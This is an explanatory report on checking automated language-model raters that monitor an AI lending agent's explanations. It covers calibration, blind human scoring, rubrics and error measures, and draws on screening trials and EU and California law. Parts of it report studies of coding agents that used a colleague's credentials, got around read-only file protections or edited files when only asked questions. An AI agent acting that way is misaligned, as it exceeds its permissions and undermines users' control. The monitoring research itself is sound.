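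Asking the rater model to state its confidence works badly. On one dataset, GPT-4's stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The paper instead prompts the model five times, each time with example judgements from a different person, and measures confidence by how much the five answers agree. This cut the gap to 9.5 points. A poor measure of confidence doesn't necessarily invalidate the guarantee, but it leaves more cases without a verdict.

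The guarantee limits only the average rate of disagreement across all the cases the rater settles, so errors could still be concentrated among, say, borrowers who write in a second language. It also counts missed violations and false flags alike, which is a serious problem when violations are rare. If 3% of the agent's explanations break the lender's rule, a rater that passes every explanation agrees with accurate reviewers 97% of the time, so it would meet a 90% target while missing every violation. The lender would therefore need a separate limit on missed violations. The paper reports tests only on comparisons between two texts and leaves scoring a single text against a standard to future work.

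The proof also assumes that live cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and then judged answers from others. The method still met its 90% target, succeeding in 90.7% of runs, but it gave a verdict on only 31.8% of cases, compared with 48.1% without the change in chatbots. Both groups of answers came from the same chat platform, however. If a lender introduces a new product during a recession, its customers, their questions and the agent's answers all change at once. The guarantee no longer applies to those cases, and the lender gets no warning from the procedure if the error rate rises.

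Confident errors are hard to catch for a similar reason. If they are common in the calibration set, the procedure sets a stricter threshold and people see more cases, but errors that are rare or missing there have little effect on the threshold. Suppose the rater always treats "thank you, that's fine" as a sign that the borrower has understood, but a few borrowers write it because they are too embarrassed to ask a question. The rater passes those cases with high confidence, so a reviewer never sees them.

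Escalated cases are also harder for people. In a sample of chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the system did not settle, compared with 90.2% on cases it did. A reviewer's answer to an escalated case is therefore less certain.

### What teams do, and why they also sample confident verdicts

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of practitioners and interviews with 20 teams about agents in use between April and November 2025. Of the 31 survey respondents with deployed agents who described how they evaluate them, 74% used human checking, 52% used automated raters and 42% used rule-based methods. Respondents could choose several answers, and 39% combined automated raters with human checking, which is about 12 of the 16 who used raters.

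These figures are rough. The sample is small and probably leans towards the researchers' own professional networks. "Deployed" includes pilots, and "human checking" covers end users who validate an agent's output as well as experts who score it. The figures show that human checking was common among these teams in 2025, but not that it was effective.

Every team interviewed by Pan and colleagues that used an automated rater also used human review. The rater gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-confidence cases, and people also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment.

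Reviewers need the random sample because the rater doesn't escalate the errors it makes confidently. Suppose the lender's rater settles 8,000 of the month's 10,000 cases and escalates 2,000. If 1% of the settled verdicts are wrong, 80 borrowers are affected, and reviewers who read only the escalated cases will see none of those errors. A random sample of 400 settled cases would contain about four of them, which is too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the problem exists.

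Changes in the escalation rate are also hard to interpret without such a sample. If the rate falls from 20% to 12% after a software update, the rater may have improved or only become more confident. Human scores on the settled cases can distinguish the two. They also give the lender data from current customers for recalibration.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medicine provides an unusually good test of using machine scores to allocate human attention. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to a system guided by AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the design. Software scored each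 examination in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Two radiologists also read any examination the software failed to process, which is the kind of safe default the lender needs.

While reading an examination, radiologists could also see the software's risk score. For higher-risk examinations, they could switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas after first looking without them.

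In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without it.

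Those figures do not show how many cancers each system missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the whole interval is below that limit. The AI system therefore passed the test of being no worse, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share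 of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI supports the idea that a machine score can direct human effort without making results worse. It gives much weaker support for letting an automated rater settle cases alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Most women in the trial had their mammograms read once instead of twice, whereas a lender that escalates only uncertain cases leaves the rest with no human review.

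Having people read the lower-scored examinations may matter a great deal. A retrospective study of the same software, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. If people had read only the top-scored examinations, they would have missed the chance to look at the other 55%. The study also found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. The same threshold can therefore select different cases after a software update, so a lender that replaces its rater has to recalibrate.

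The trial also had a much clearer measure of success than a lender would. A biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer, and a cancer registry later shows which cancers screening missed. No equivalent test exists for whether a borrower received an adequate explanation, so a lender would have to rely mainly on reviewers' opinions and, to a lesser extent, on later complaints and missed payments.

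Other differences make the result harder to transfer. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and one version of the software scored them, whereas a lender may change its agent's model or instructions several times a year. Most of the radiologists had over five years' experience. Because the software both allocated the readings and highlighted suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from allocation.

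The lender cannot assume it would get the same result, but it could use the same method to find out. It could randomly assign half its cases to full human review and half to escalation by score, then compare complaints, missed payments and the verdicts of a separate panel that reads a sample from both groups.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to automated decisions in lending. It gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, a specific law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The lender therefore needs a way for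 customers to send their case to a person, whatever the rater's confidence.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person is nominally involved. SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency, gave banks scores for how likely people were to repay loans. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court did not rule on agents, but by the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if reviewers almost always accept it. EU data-protection authorities also say in guidelines that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

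Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include most of those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny), override an output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An agent that only arranges repayment plans may fall outside the creditworthiness category, so the lender would need legal advice.

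These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Because the prohibition covers adverse outcomes, an insurer has to escalate every proposed refusal, even when its automated rater reports high confidence. If software blocks a request because no clinician has answered in time, the insurer may have to show that the software did not unlawfully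 delay care.

A newer California bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying solely on AI systems to fire or discipline workers, according to the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). A California Legislature analysis adds that an employer relying primarily on such a system would have to assign a person to investigate independently. That person would look for supporting evidence in sources such as personnel files, the worker's output and interviews with witnesses.

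The legislature had sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom by early September 2026, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law's summary, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025, and HR Dive reported that he considered its notification rules unfocused. Employers should therefore check the new bill's status and final text before designing a process around it. New California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify another date, according to the legal briefing *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

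### Whether reviewers can do what the law assumes

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requirements of this kind mistakenly assume people can perform the oversight expected of them. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people often cannot provide this oversight because they defer to wrong advice and override good advice. Experiments on approving agents' actions raise similar doubts.

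Green also objects that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and takes the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to examine the justification and evidence before the agency proceeds.

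The best reply is that a reviewer can do more than give a second opinion on the same data. A person who phones the grieving borrower may learn that her income is about to fall, which neither the agent nor the rater could have known. Similarly, the investigator in SB 947's independent investigation collects evidence that the system may not have used. A reviewer with enough authority can also make an exception to the lender's policy, which an agent that follows the policy correctly cannot do.

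Reviewers sometimes resist a machine's advice, too. In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1% or so of examinations unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, while finding more cancers overall than the control group. But the radiologists were specialists who could learn from follow-up tests, whereas a reviewer of hardship plans may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

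This reply answers the claim that human review is useless, but most of Green's argument still stands. Extra information helps only if the reviewer has time to seek it and permission to act on it. A lender could give reviewers 30 seconds per case and show them only the proposed plan, yet still record a human decision every time. None of the laws above sets a maximum error rate for reviewers. A firm that counts human approval as a safeguard should therefore test its reviewers as it tests its rater, and keep the code checks and spending limits that work even when a reviewer misses something.

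## Drawing a sample and scoring it blind

A firm that tests its automated rater on a sample of finished cases needs *blind scoring*, in which reviewers score the cases without seeing the rater's verdicts. The firm then measures the rater against the reviewers' score, called the *reference score*. This score has to be independent of the rater's verdict because a reviewer who has seen the verdict tends to score closer to it, which makes the rater look more accurate than it is.

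### The procedure

Suppose that the lender's rater has scored the explanation in each of a month's 10,000 cases, passing 9,600 and flagging 400 as breaches. The lender can test it in eight steps:

1. Define the population. List every case that the result should cover, here all 10,000. If the rater timed out on some cases, keep them on the list as a separate group.
2. Freeze the rater and the rubric, which is the written guidance for applying the rule. Fix the rubric's wording and the rater's model version, prompt and settings until the comparison is finished.
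3. Draw cases at random with known probabilities. Split the list into *strata*, groups sampled at different rates. The lender might draw 200 of the 9,600 passed cases (1 in 48) and 100 of the 400 flagged ones (1 in 4), and record both rates so that it can weight the results.
4. Remove the rater's verdict, explanation and confidence, along with any later trace of them, such as a colleague's correction to an escalated message. Shuffle the 300 cases. Somebody who will not score them should do this.
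5. Assemble the evidence. Each file needs the conversation, the plan and the account data as they stood when the agent sent its message.
6. Have two reviewers score every case separately, each giving a reason.
7. Adjudicate. A third person, who also cannot see the rater's verdict, settles any disagreement. Keep the original scores as well.
8. Lock the reference scores, and only then compare them with the rater's verdicts.

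The lender freezes the rater because the result holds only for the version tested. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a review of how language-model raters can mislead people who build search engines, makes the same point. It recommends repeating the comparison with human scores periodically, because providers may update or retire a model without notice.

Changes to the rubric belong in a pilot, before the rubric is frozen. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, revised its rubric several times. One revision counted an agent as abstaining if it blocked the problematic step but finished the safe parts of the task, a case the automated rater had at first missed. Three people then scored 200 responses in a formal round, and the rater disagreed with their majority on four. Later, three annotators who were not authors scored 80 responses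 to new tasks, and the rater disagreed with them on two.

The formal round also needs cases that nobody used to develop the rater. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, already had 100 runs labelled by five people. Those labels had been available while the rater was being built, so its team labelled a second, blinded sample of 100 runs.

Reviewers also need to see the same evidence as the automated rater. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, three experts labelled 100 runs using only the instructions, task completion criteria and record of database changes that the rater had. Any disagreement between the experts and the rater therefore cannot be due to a difference in information.

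Teams can settle disagreements between reviewers through discussion or by asking a third reviewer to decide. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 runs separately, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time. They discussed any disagreement until they settled on a label. Discussion can bring up a detail that one person overlooked, but it can also let the more confident person win. Using a third reviewer who reads both written reasons partly avoids that problem.

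Mishra and colleagues left out the one case out of 208 on which their two annotators disagreed. If more cases were disputed, leaving them out would make the rater look more accurate than it is, because disputed cases are often the hard ones. In the sample that five people labelled for *ScopeBench*, eight of the rater's nine false flags were on runs where one or two of the five had also seen a breach.

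Comparing the locked scores with the rater's verdicts can also expose human mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. An expert later reviewed the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. The labels the annotators had originally applied were usually right, but for most attributes they had missed many examples, often about half.

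For the same reason, the lender should reread the cases where the human score and the rater's score disagree, but it should report the result both before and after any corrections. On a pass-or-fail score, correcting the human score in one of these cases always produces an agreement, so rereading only these cases can raise the rater's apparent accuracy but not lower it. Rereading some of the cases where the scores agreed would show whether both were wrong in the same way.

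### Why the sample needs cases that passed

Reviewers who read only escalated cases never see the rater's confident errors. A sample of only flagged cases can reveal false flags (compliant cases that the rater marked as breaches) but not missed violations (breaches that the rater passed).

Suppose that 300 of the lender's 400 flags are correct. The rater has caught every breach that month if the 9,600 passed cases contain none, but only a third of the breaches if they contain 600. Reviewers who read all 400 flagged cases would find the same 300 breaches either way, so they could not tell from those cases whether the rater was very good or poor. In a random sample of 200 passed cases, they would find no breaches if the rater had caught them all and about 12 if it had caught only a third.

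The same reasoning applies to any filter used before sampling. The second *ScopeBench* sample contained equal numbers of runs that the rater had passed and flagged, but the team drew them all from runs that had failed a mechanical check, so the sample tests the rater only on such runs. If the lender sampled only from cases that ended in a complaint, it would learn nothing about customers who misunderstood their plan and never complained.

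### How a machine's verdict changes the human score

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested the effect of seeing a machine's verdict first. They gave 150 Spanish participants three criminal cases each, with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

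One group judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's rating and chose whether to confirm or change it. The other group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, replaced the three options for the participants' own judgement with a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases, and seeing its rating shifted people's judgements toward the wrong answer even though the evidence was deliberately clear. When the statements in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had seen the wrong rating put it at 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages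 were 79.8 and 70.8.

Judging first did not protect people's accuracy once they saw the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, accuracy in the group that judged first fell from 66.2% to 43.2% when they had to confirm or change that rating, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. The lender therefore has to lock each reviewer's first score before the reviewer sees the rater's verdict, so that the score stays blind.

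Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the machine's wrong rating, while 67 chose "medium". A reviewer who must choose between pass and fail has no middle option, so similar doubts might lead some reviewers to agree with the automated rater. The participants were members of the public judging short, artificial cases, and trained reviewers may behave differently. Seeing a correct rating seemed to help in the first experiment, but that advantage disappeared in the second. Even if seeing a correct verdict does help reviewers, a score that depends on the rater cannot be used to test the rater.

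In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in excerpts from community conversations, a subjective task on which people often disagree. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, and when the researchers used the resulting labels as the reference, the model's measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions also did not save time. On the main dataset, people averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the increase.

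Letting people correct the rater does not solve the problem, because they may not concentrate on its worst mistakes. In the experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants adjusted 60% of the algorithm's recommendations with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, they also changed them by less.

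Laura Dietz, the first author of the search-engine review, describes a further danger in her essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. Many evaluation tools show a person the rater's score, record the person's corrections and add those corrections to the rater's prompt as examples. If the score has already influenced the person, the corrections carry some of the rater's errors back into the rater. The next comparison shows better agreement, which the firm may mistake for improvement. Dietz cites Agudo and colleagues for the claim that this sequence usually leads to "blind agreement". That overstates their result, since only a sixth of participants in the first experiment endorsed the wrong rating, but the feedback problem can arise even when the score influences people only partly.

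Mishra and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a model to provoke breaches in their flight-booking agent and used the rater's verdicts as part of the reward. During training, flagged breaches of a critical rule requiring the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. A firm that tunes its agent on a rater's verdicts should therefore draw a new blind sample afterwards.

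Reviewers may have to see the rater's verdict in some settings, such as daily work on escalated cases. For those settings, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong verdicts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### A rubric for an adequate explanation

Dietz and colleagues also criticise blind scoring. Reviewers working alone have to compare a long answer with a complicated standard and reduce the result to a single score. They overlook things, interpret the standard differently from one another and change their criteria as they go. The essay recommends dividing a complex judgement into smaller steps and asking for reasons at each one.

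For the rule "explain the plan's consequences adequately", the lender might ask reviewers to read the whole conversation, the plan and the account terms, then answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to four questions:

1. Did the agent correctly state how the plan affects interest, fees and the total to repay?
2. Did it correctly state how the plan affects the customer's credit record?
3. Did it say what happens if the customer misses a payment under the plan?
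4. Did it answer the customer's questions and correct any misunderstanding that the conversation shows?

| Score | When to give it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | All four answers are "yes" | The passage that supports each answer |
| Fail | At least one answer is "no" | The missing or wrong statement, or the uncorrected misunderstanding |
| Cannot tell | No answer is "no", but the file lacks something needed to answer at least one question | What is missing |

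If a borrower writes "great, so the interest stops now" and the agent replies "Glad I could help", the case fails on the fourth question, even if an earlier message described the interest correctly. "Cannot tell" is only for gaps in the file, such as a phone call without a transcript. When the file is complete but the decision is close, the reviewer should choose pass or fail and mark the case as a close call.

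The questions express the lender's interpretation of its rule, so its compliance staff should approve them before the freeze. The questions also have to settle predictable disputes, such as whether a statement in an attachment counts. The fourth question requires most of the judgement. The others work like a method Dietz favours, in which experts list the information a good answer must contain and a language model looks for it. Her essay gives no test results for that method.

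Reviewers can score on a numerical scale instead of marking pass or fail. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two sets of scores match exactly. Agreement was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

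Agreement depended much more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for the quality of chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale. Judging whether an explanation is adequate is closer to the two quality tasks, which are subjective, so the lender should not expect agreement of 0.85 just because it uses a 0-to-5 scale.

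The study did not test pass-or-fail scoring, so it cannot show whether a 0-to-5 scale would be better for the lender. Pass or fail suits the rule because the lender has to decide whether to correct the explanation. With a numerical scale, the lender would also have to choose the lowest acceptable score. Either way, the rater and the reviewers should use the same scale, since Li and colleagues found that some models' scores on subjective tasks changed considerably when only the scale changed.

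### A small published example

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied coding agents that do more than their users ask. They took real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a language model play the user from that point. Separate automated raters then checked the continued sessions, or audits, for agents that used a colleague's login credentials, got around the protection on a read-only file, or changed files when the user had only asked questions.

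To test these raters, the researchers selected 30 audits, ten per rater. Each set of ten contained four that the rater had flagged, three that it had cleared and three borderline cases. A case counted as borderline if the rater had marked it as a tough call or if a more general rater had given it a high score for overeagerness.

One person read the transcripts using the rater's rubric. This reviewer could not see the verdict, which model the agent used or, in the read-only cases, whether the researchers had added an explicit rule against editing such files. The reviewer recorded whether the behaviour was present, with "can't tell" as an option, and whether the decision was a tough call and why.

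The reviewer agreed with the credentials rater on all ten cases and with the read-only rater on all eight that the reviewer could decide. The reviewer agreed with the questions-only rater on seven of ten. In each of the other three, the agent had edited a file while answering a question, but changed only comments, a Markdown document or a file of background notes. The reviewer did not count these edits because they left the program's behaviour unchanged. However, the rubric covered "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering" and made no exception for minor edits.

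Lim and Neo concluded that the reviewer had misread the rubric, and they kept its strict wording. The rubric's text supports them, and they published the original disagreements. But they decided after seeing which answer favoured the rater, and someone who did not know which verdict was the rater's would have been better placed to decide. The rubric may also be too strict, since a user might not mind an extra comment in a file. The choice has a large effect, because on the reviewer's reading only 55% of that rater's flags would be correct after weighting.

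The lender could face the same problem if a reviewer passes an explanation that leaves out a $2 fee. A pilot would probably reveal the disagreement, and the lender could then add a sentence on small omissions before the formal round.

In the two "can't tell" cases, both from the read-only set, the transcript did not show whether the agent had got around the protection. Lim and Neo left them out of the agreement figures instead of counting them as compliant. That is reasonable, but it means "eight out of eight" covers only the cases with enough evidence. The lender should publish the number of undecided cases next to its agreement figure and find out what information its records lack.

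The researchers say the test can detect a badly miscalibrated rater but cannot give a precise error rate. It is especially weak at detecting missed violations because it included only three clearly negative cases per rater. If one in ten of a rater's negatives were wrong, a random draw of three would contain no errors 73% of the time. The study had only one reviewer, so it also could not measure how often two people would disagree.

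### What blinding cannot remove

Blinding hides the rater's verdict from the reviewer, but the two may still share assumptions. Both follow the same rubric, so if it leaves out a consequence that matters to borrowers, both will pass explanations that omit it. The lender could check the rubric by phoning a few borrowers and asking them to describe their plan in their own words.

Reviewers may also have learned the rater's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated system that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People who weren't warned about errors misclassified 35% of those patterns, compared with 4% for people working without the system. In a later phase, the rates were 24% and 6%. Reviewers who spend their week reading the rater's explanations on escalated cases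 may similarly repeat its mistakes when scoring blind. The lender would do better to use people who rarely see the rater's output.

Missing evidence can also mislead both the rater and the reviewers. If a borrower said on the phone that she had misunderstood the plan and nobody added the call to the file, the rater and both reviewers may all pass the explanation and so agree on the wrong score. Reviewers who see only what the rater saw, as in *MM-ToolSandBox*, cannot detect this error. For part of the sample, the lender could have reviewers score each case once on the rater's evidence and again after checking call recordings and later complaints. Changes in the scores would show how often the usual file is inadequate.

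Reviewers may also be able to guess the verdict from how the firm selects cases. In the lender's sample of 300, a third of the cases are flagged, compared with 4% of all cases. Reviewers who know this will expect many breaches and may read doubtful explanations more harshly. They may also infer the verdict from the order of the files if flagged cases come first. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem when experts compared pairs of agent-built products such as games, by hiding which method had produced each product and randomising which side of the screen it appeared on. The lender can shuffle its files and keep the sampling rates from reviewers, but experienced reviewers may still notice that the sample contains more bad explanations than their ordinary work.

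## Measuring the automated rater's errors

After locking the reviewers' scores, the lender can compare them with the rater's verdicts. The lender should count missed violations and false flags separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. A missed violation leaves a borrower with an inadequate explanation, while a false flag takes up some of a reviewer's time.

### The error table

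In a hypothetical month, the agent explains 10,000 plans, and 200 of the explanations break the rule. The rater catches 160 of these violations and misses 40. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 compliant explanations. A real lender would have to estimate these counts from its sample, and its reviewers would make some mistakes, but for now we assume that the counts are known and the human scores are correct.

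| | Rater flags | Rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Compliant | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of violations that the rater catches: 160 / 200 = 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of compliant cases that it passes: 9,506 / 9,800 = 97%.
- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right: 160 / 454 = 35%.

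Precision is low despite the high specificity because there are 49 compliant cases for every violation, so wrongly flagging 3% of them produces more false flags than there are violations. If 20% of explanations broke the rule instead of 2%, a rater with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 87%. The lender therefore can't expect a precision figure from a vendor's test set to hold for its own customers.

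A rater needs high specificity as well as high sensitivity. The rater that Mishra and colleagues tested on their flight-booking agent caught 38 of 42 violations, a sensitivity of 90%. But it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant instances, so its specificity was only 27% and about three in four flags were wrong. A reviewer who kept receiving such flags would soon have good reason to ignore them.

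### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The lender's rater agrees with the reviewers on 160 + 9,506 cases, or 96.7%. A rater that never flags anything would agree with them on 98%, although it would miss every violation.

Real raters can fail this comparison too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On policy compliance, every evaluator's weighted agreement with the human labels was between 0.595 and 0.672, below the 0.688 that answering "compliant" every time would have scored. Giving the strongest language model rater the policy document lowered its score to 0.460. The low scores may partly reflect unreliable human labels, since the annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time.

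To calculate Cohen's kappa, let *A* be the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

To find *E*, suppose the reviewers and the rater each kept their own rate of flagging but flagged cases at random. The reviewers mark 2% of cases as violations and the rater flags 4.54%, so

*E* = (0.02 × 0.0454) + (0.98 × 0.9546) = 0.936,

κ = (0.967 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936) ≈ 0.47.

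For the rater that never flags anything, raw agreement (*A*) is 0.98, which looks excellent. But *E* is also 0.98, so kappa is 0, which shows that the rater is useless.

One problem with requiring a minimum kappa, say 0.6, before using a rater is that the usual verbal labels for kappa values are only conventions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) calls the kappa of 0.71 between its rater and human annotators "substantial", while *AdversaBench* (2026) calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate".

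Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If 20% of explanations broke the rule, the lender's rater would have a kappa of 0.79 instead of 0.47, with the same sensitivity and specificity. When violations are very rare, kappa can fall to zero or below even though the rater and the reviewers agree on nearly every case. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, a single rater had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.02 on another that hardly ever occurred.

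Raters with the same kappa can also make very different errors. Suppose a second rater raises no false flags but catches only 63 of the 200 violations. Its kappa is also 0.47, but it misses 137 violations, compared with the first rater's 40. Which rater is better depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how much work it takes to check a false flag, and kappa doesn't account for either.

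In published results, automated raters have been both too strict and too lenient. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents whose tools silently return errors, reports 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.318 for its rater over 100 runs. In 22 of the 24 disagreements, the rater marked a run as unsolved that most of the human annotators had accepted. Such strictness is tolerable if a person will check the rater's rejections. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) agreed with people on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, with a kappa of 0.14. People had found five violations in those runs, and the committee found one of them. Five violations are too few for a reliable estimate, but missing four is worrying for a committee meant to catch them.

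Some researchers replace kappa with measures that rare labels affect less. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For a pass-or-fail score, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. PABAK and AC1 would mislead the lender, however, because they score its rater (0.93 and 0.96) lower than the rater that never flags anything (0.96 and 0.98).

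Kappa is still useful for comparing raters on the same sample, or for comparing the rater with a second person. In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, pairs of people had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, only slightly above the rater's 0.71. But the lender should use the four counts in the table to decide whether to use a rater, and publish those counts with any kappa it reports.

### When violations are rare

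Most of the lender's missed violations are hard to find because they are scattered among thousands of compliant cases. Only 40 of the 9,546 passed cases (0.42%) are violations. A random sample of 300 passed cases would contain 1.3 violations on average, and about 28% of samples that size would contain none. In those samples, the lender would find no missed violations even though the rater misses one in five.

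A sample without any missed violations does still put a limit on how common they can be. If a proportion *p* of passed cases are violations, the chance that *n* random cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

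*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no missed violations in 300 cases, the bound is about 3 / 300, or 1%. For 9,546 passed cases, that is about 95 missed violations. The clean sample is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 95 missed violations, and the actual number, 40, is well within that range.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper bound on the rate of an event that did not occur in *n* cases as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They warn against concluding that a drug is safe because a few patients in an early trial had no side effects. The same warning applies to a rater that makes no mistakes on 20 test cases, since the upper bound on its error rate is still about 14%.

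The bound assumes that the lender drew the cases at random and that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they miss some, the true rate could be higher.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those they must give to the other side. They can check the search with *elusion testing*, which means reading a random sample of the documents it excluded. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which an order required the plaintiff to do this.

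A search or a rater can have a low rate of missed items and still miss most of what it should find. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that were kept. Suppose the lender's rater again misses 40 violations, but in a month with only 50. The rate among passed cases is still about 0.4%, but sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 20%. The lender can tell these situations apart only because it also samples flagged cases.

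### Setting an acceptance test in advance

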